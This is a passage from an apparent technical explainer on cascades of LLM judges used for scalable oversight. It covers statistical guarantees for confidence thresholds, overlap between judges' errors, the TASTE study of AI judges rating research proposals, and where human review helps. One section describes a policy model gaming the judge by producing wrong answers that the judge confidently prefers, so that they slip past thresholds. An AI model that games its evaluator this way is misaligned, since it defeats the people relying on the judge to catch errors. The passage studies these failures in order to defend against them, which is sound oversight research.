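Both judges can have the same accuracy, d' and M-ratio in all three rows, so someone comparing those figures couldn't tell that one combination is eight points more accurate than another.

Shared errors matter even more for the 80 confident mistakes. One safeguard is to run a second judge on the 640 accepted verdicts and have a person review any disagreements. This exposes 40 of the 80 errors if the second judge repeats half of them, but only about three if it repeats 96%.

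Measuring how much two judges' errors overlap requires both judges' verdicts on the same labelled pairs. The most useful figure is the share of the first judge's errors that the second corrects, calculated separately for confident and doubtful verdicts. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 corrected 80% of JEV's errors overall, compared with the 93% we would expect if the two judges' errors were independent.

Adding more judges doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch also combined the judges into juries that returned the median verdict, and no jury was reliably more accurate than its best member.

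### Thresholds with a guarantee

A pipeline often needs a promise, such as "at least 90% of accepted verdicts agree with people". Jung, Brahman and Choi's *Trust or Escalate* (2025) provides a way to make one. As Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, set it out, the procedure works as follows:

1. Collect pairs with human labels that resemble the ones the judge will see in use.
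2. Start with a very strict confidence threshold and count the accepted verdicts, n, and the errors among them, k.
3. Find the highest true error rate that would still produce k or fewer errors with a probability of at least δ, say 5%. This is the upper bound on the error rate.
4. If the bound is within the target, lower the threshold a little and repeat. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

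In the running example, 80 errors in 640 accepted verdicts give an upper bound of about 15% on the error rate, so the developer can promise 85% agreement but not 90%. The cautious judge, with no errors in 240 accepted verdicts, has an upper bound of 1.2%. Small samples cannot support strong promises. Promising 95% agreement requires at least 59 accepted verdicts with no errors, or 93 with one.

Lowering the threshold step by step makes sense only if errors become more common as confidence falls. Jin and colleagues describe this monotonicity as an assumption behind the guarantee and show that it can fail. With GPT-4 as the judge, agreement with people did not always rise with confidence, whether the confidence came from the model's own probabilities or from the method that Jung and colleagues devised. (That method shows the judge sample preferences from several imaginary annotators and averages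 its probabilities across them.)

The promise holds without monotonicity if the developer fixes the list of thresholds in advance. A false promise can then happen only if the first bad threshold on the list passes its test, and the chance of that is at most δ. Without monotonicity, however, the developer loses coverage when a cluster of errors near the top of the scale stops the procedure before it has accepted many verdicts.

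Jin and colleagues try to improve the ranking of verdicts by confidence. They train a small neural network on the judge's probabilities under many different sets of sample preferences. Training penalises the network whenever its confidence in a verdict that people accept does not exceed its confidence in one they reject by a safety margin. Without that margin, and apart from ties, training minimises 1 − AUC2, so this is a direct attempt to improve type-2 sensitivity. They also derive a limit on how much worse the ranking can be on new pairs.

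In the experiments, the learned confidence met the target agreement more often than standard confidence measures did. However, the full method requires many runs of the judge, one for every subset of each annotator's examples. With five annotators and five examples each, that comes to 155 runs per verdict.

Another fix is for judges that choose among more than two answers. As the number of answers grows, the judge spreads its probability more thinly, and its confidence becomes less reliable for ranking its verdicts. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the judge's agreement with people at 20 confidence thresholds. When Qwen2.5-72B chose among 5 summaries, the higher threshold had lower agreement in 14% of the comparisons between thresholds. With 20 summaries, this rose to 34%.

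Their solution first draws up a shortlist that contains the answer people prefer with probability at least 1 − α. The judge then picks from the shortlist, or abstains, with an error rate of at most ε. Together these guarantee agreement with people of at least (1 − ε)(1 − α), or 81% if both α and ε are 10%. The combined guarantee needs a separate monotonicity assumption, that stricter thresholds do not make the shortlist more likely to miss the preferred answer.

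The JEV cascade uses a related rule but aims to stay within two points of the second judge's accuracy. Li and colleagues, who developed JEV, compared two versions of the rule. The simple version accepts a threshold if the cascade's measured loss on the labelled pairs is at most two points. The cautious version applies the same limit to a pessimistic estimate of the loss, 1.645 standard errors above the measured loss. On the PPE pairs, a threshold of 0.9 lost exactly two points and passed the simple test, but its pessimistic estimate was a loss of 4.3 points, so the cautious version used 0.95 instead.

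In simulations, the simple version exceeded the two-point limit 40% to 50% of the time, however many labels it had. The cautious version exceeded it about 5% of the time with 96 labels, and 0.6% when RewardBench and JudgeBench each had their own threshold. Separate thresholds help because a mixed sample can hide losses on the weaker benchmark. With GPT-5.6 as second judge, for example, the simple version set a threshold of 0.7 on the 96 mixed pairs, and the cascade then lost 4.8 points on JudgeBench.

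### Answers that mislead a confident judge

All these guarantees depend on future pairs resembling the labelled ones. Using the judge to train models or select answers makes that less likely, because it favours the answers the judge prefers, including those it prefers by mistake.

In the running example, the judge confidently prefers the wrong answer in 80 of the 1,000 pairs, or 8%. Suppose a system writes ten different wrong answers to a prompt and submits the one the judge likes best. If each has an independent 8% chance of winning confidently, at least one will do so 57% of the time. Real attempts would resemble one another, so the true figure would be lower. But the errors selected this way are the ones the judge is highly confident about, so a cascade would not pass them on.

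JEV's results on RM-Bench suggest how a judge handles such answers. When the better answer was written more elaborately, 1.5% of JEV's verdicts with a confidence of 0.9 or more were wrong, compared with 7.9% when the worse answer was more elaborate. (These figures average both orders, so they are lower than the single-order ones given earlier.) A developer who had calibrated on the first kind of pair could honestly have promised an error rate below 5%, but the rate would have exceeded that on the second kind.

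On the misleading pairs, JEV's confident verdicts were wrong less often as its confidence rose. It erred on 17% of verdicts with a confidence between 0.90 and 0.95, 12% of those between 0.95 and 0.99, and only 1.4% of those at 0.99 or above. A threshold of 0.99 would therefore have kept the cascade as accurate as GPT-6, but it would have escalated 76% of the pairs. With a threshold of 0.9, the cascade lost one point of accuracy.

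This helps only a developer who knows that the answers have become misleading. The RM-Bench test is also mild, because nobody had optimised its answers against JEV. A model trained to produce answers that JEV prefers might find wrong ones that score above 0.99, and no fixed threshold would protect against those.

### Verdicts that people struggle to check

The pairs discussed so far mostly have answers that someone can verify, but scalable oversight also has to cover questions where experts disagree, such as which research project is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested AI judges on one such question in *TASTE*. They asked ten AI safety researchers to give scores out of five to research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, and kept 92 pairs in which a researcher who reported strong confidence had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other.

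Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best of 19 models, agreed 60% of the time, plus or minus about 10 points. The other models were close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranked among the best on general tests of AI agents.

Part of the failure came from the models focusing on how well a proposal answered its prompt, which the researchers had told them not to do. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts. Its overall score implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a prompt. Swapping the order of the proposals also moved some models' probabilities by up to 25 points.

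A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, while Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web. More effort might raise both figures. Fable 5 did improve from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer.

Signal detection theory suggests that a judge like this couldn't help much by knowing when it is wrong. An ideal judge with 60% accuracy would be right on about 66% of the more confident half of its verdicts. To match the researchers' 77%, it would have to accept only its most confident 5% or so. M-ratio is too unstable near chance to be useful here. Even AUC2 would be uninformative, because the ideal value at this accuracy is only 0.58 and, with 92 pairs, the interval would extend about 0.12 either side.

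### People's confidence, and what discussion does to it

*TASTE* is also a small experiment on whether people know when their own judgements are unreliable. Four researchers rated the proposals for each prompt, first alone and then after discussing them in pairs. The table shows how often their preferences matched those of the other pair, whom they had not spoken to.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
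|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not raise overall agreement, but it made strong confidence a better sign of agreement. If we count agreement with the other pair as being right, these figures give the researchers an AUC2 of about 0.50 before discussion and about 0.56 after. The evidence is thin, since only 65 of the comparisons after discussion involved strong confidence, and weak confidence still went with slightly more agreement than medium.

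Recordings of the discussions suggest why they helped. Baig and colleagues traced 17% of the disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal and 9% to one not knowing about earlier work, both of which a conversation can correct. Another 23% came from different expectations about how well a technique would work, and 21% from valuing importance, novelty and feasibility differently. A conversation can reveal these differences but may not resolve them.

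Debate, a proposal for scalable oversight in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, relies on a similar hope that each side will expose the other's flaws. Researchers usually ask whether a debate makes the judge more accurate, but for a cascade they should also ask whether it changes the number of confident errors. Suppose a debate raises the accuracy of the judge in the running example from 80% to 83%, but its persuasive arguments also raise the number of confident errors from 80 to 120. The highest accuracy that any reviewer could achieve would then fall from 92% to 88%.

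Human reviewers' confidence can also improve the cascade after the judge has passed a pair to them. Take the weaker reviewer from the start of the section, who is right on 70% of the 360 pairs. Suppose this reviewer is sure about half of them, and is right on 80% of that half and 60% of the rest. The judge was right on 66.7% of the 360. If it is equally accurate on both halves, the best policy is to follow the reviewer when the reviewer is sure and the judge otherwise. This gets 264 pairs right instead of 252 and raises the cascade's accuracy from 81.2% to 82.4%.

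Under this policy, the reviewer should decide before seeing the judge's verdict. Li and colleagues note that showing a second judge the first one's verdict gives the second judge more information but makes its errors depend on the first judge's. A human reviewer who defers to a judge that looks confident could add nothing while appearing to confirm its mistakes.

### Choosing a judge, a threshold and what people review

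To choose a first judge, a developer should run each candidate and the intended second judge on the same labelled pairs, then compare the accuracy and cost of the whole cascade at several thresholds. No measure of the first judge alone can replace this comparison. GPT-OSS 120B had the highest ratio of observed to expected AUC2 in the JudgeBench comparison above, at 1.09. But when Li and colleagues used it as the first judge and GPT-6 as the second, with a threshold of 0.7 set by their simple rule, the cascade lost 7.4 points on JudgeBench. With GPT-4.1 mini as the first judge, the cascade stayed within a point of GPT-6 but sent it so many JudgeBench pairs that the cascade cost 98% as much as GPT-6 alone. Using a reward model's margin as the confidence signal gained 2.8 points on RewardBench but lost 6.7 on JudgeBench.

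M-ratio is more useful to someone who is trying to improve a judge's confidence reports.

To set a threshold, a developer needs the error rate of the accepted verdicts, with an upper bound from local labels. AUC2 can't supply it, because the same ranking can go with very different error rates. Calibrated probabilities would give the error rate directly, but the developer would need labels to check the calibration. About 100 labels for each kind of task were enough for the cautious rule in the JEV study, though the right number depends on how strong a guarantee the developer wants to make.

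Human review should go where it changes the most decisions. The expected gain from a review is the reviewer's chance of being right minus the judge's. In the running example, a reviewer who is right 85% of the time adds about 18 right decisions per 100 reviews of low-confidence pairs. On high-confidence pairs, where the judge is right 87.5% of the time, replacing its verdicts with the reviewer's loses 2 or 3 right decisions per 100 reviews. If reviewers are much better at some kinds of question than others, they should start with low-confidence verdicts on the questions they are good at.

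Reviewers should still check a random sample of the accepted verdicts, because nothing else will reveal that confident errors have become more common. Suppose the error rate among accepted verdicts rises from 1.5% to 7.9%, the rates found on the two kinds of RM-Bench pair. If reviewers check 100 accepted verdicts and raise an alarm at five or more errors, they will detect the rise about 90% of the time. If the rate stays at 1.5%, they will raise a false alarm about 2% of the time. This works only if reviewers can recognise an error. On research proposals like those in *TASTE*, experts agree with each other about three quarters of the time even on the clearest pairs, so most of the "errors" reviewers find could be ordinary disagreement.
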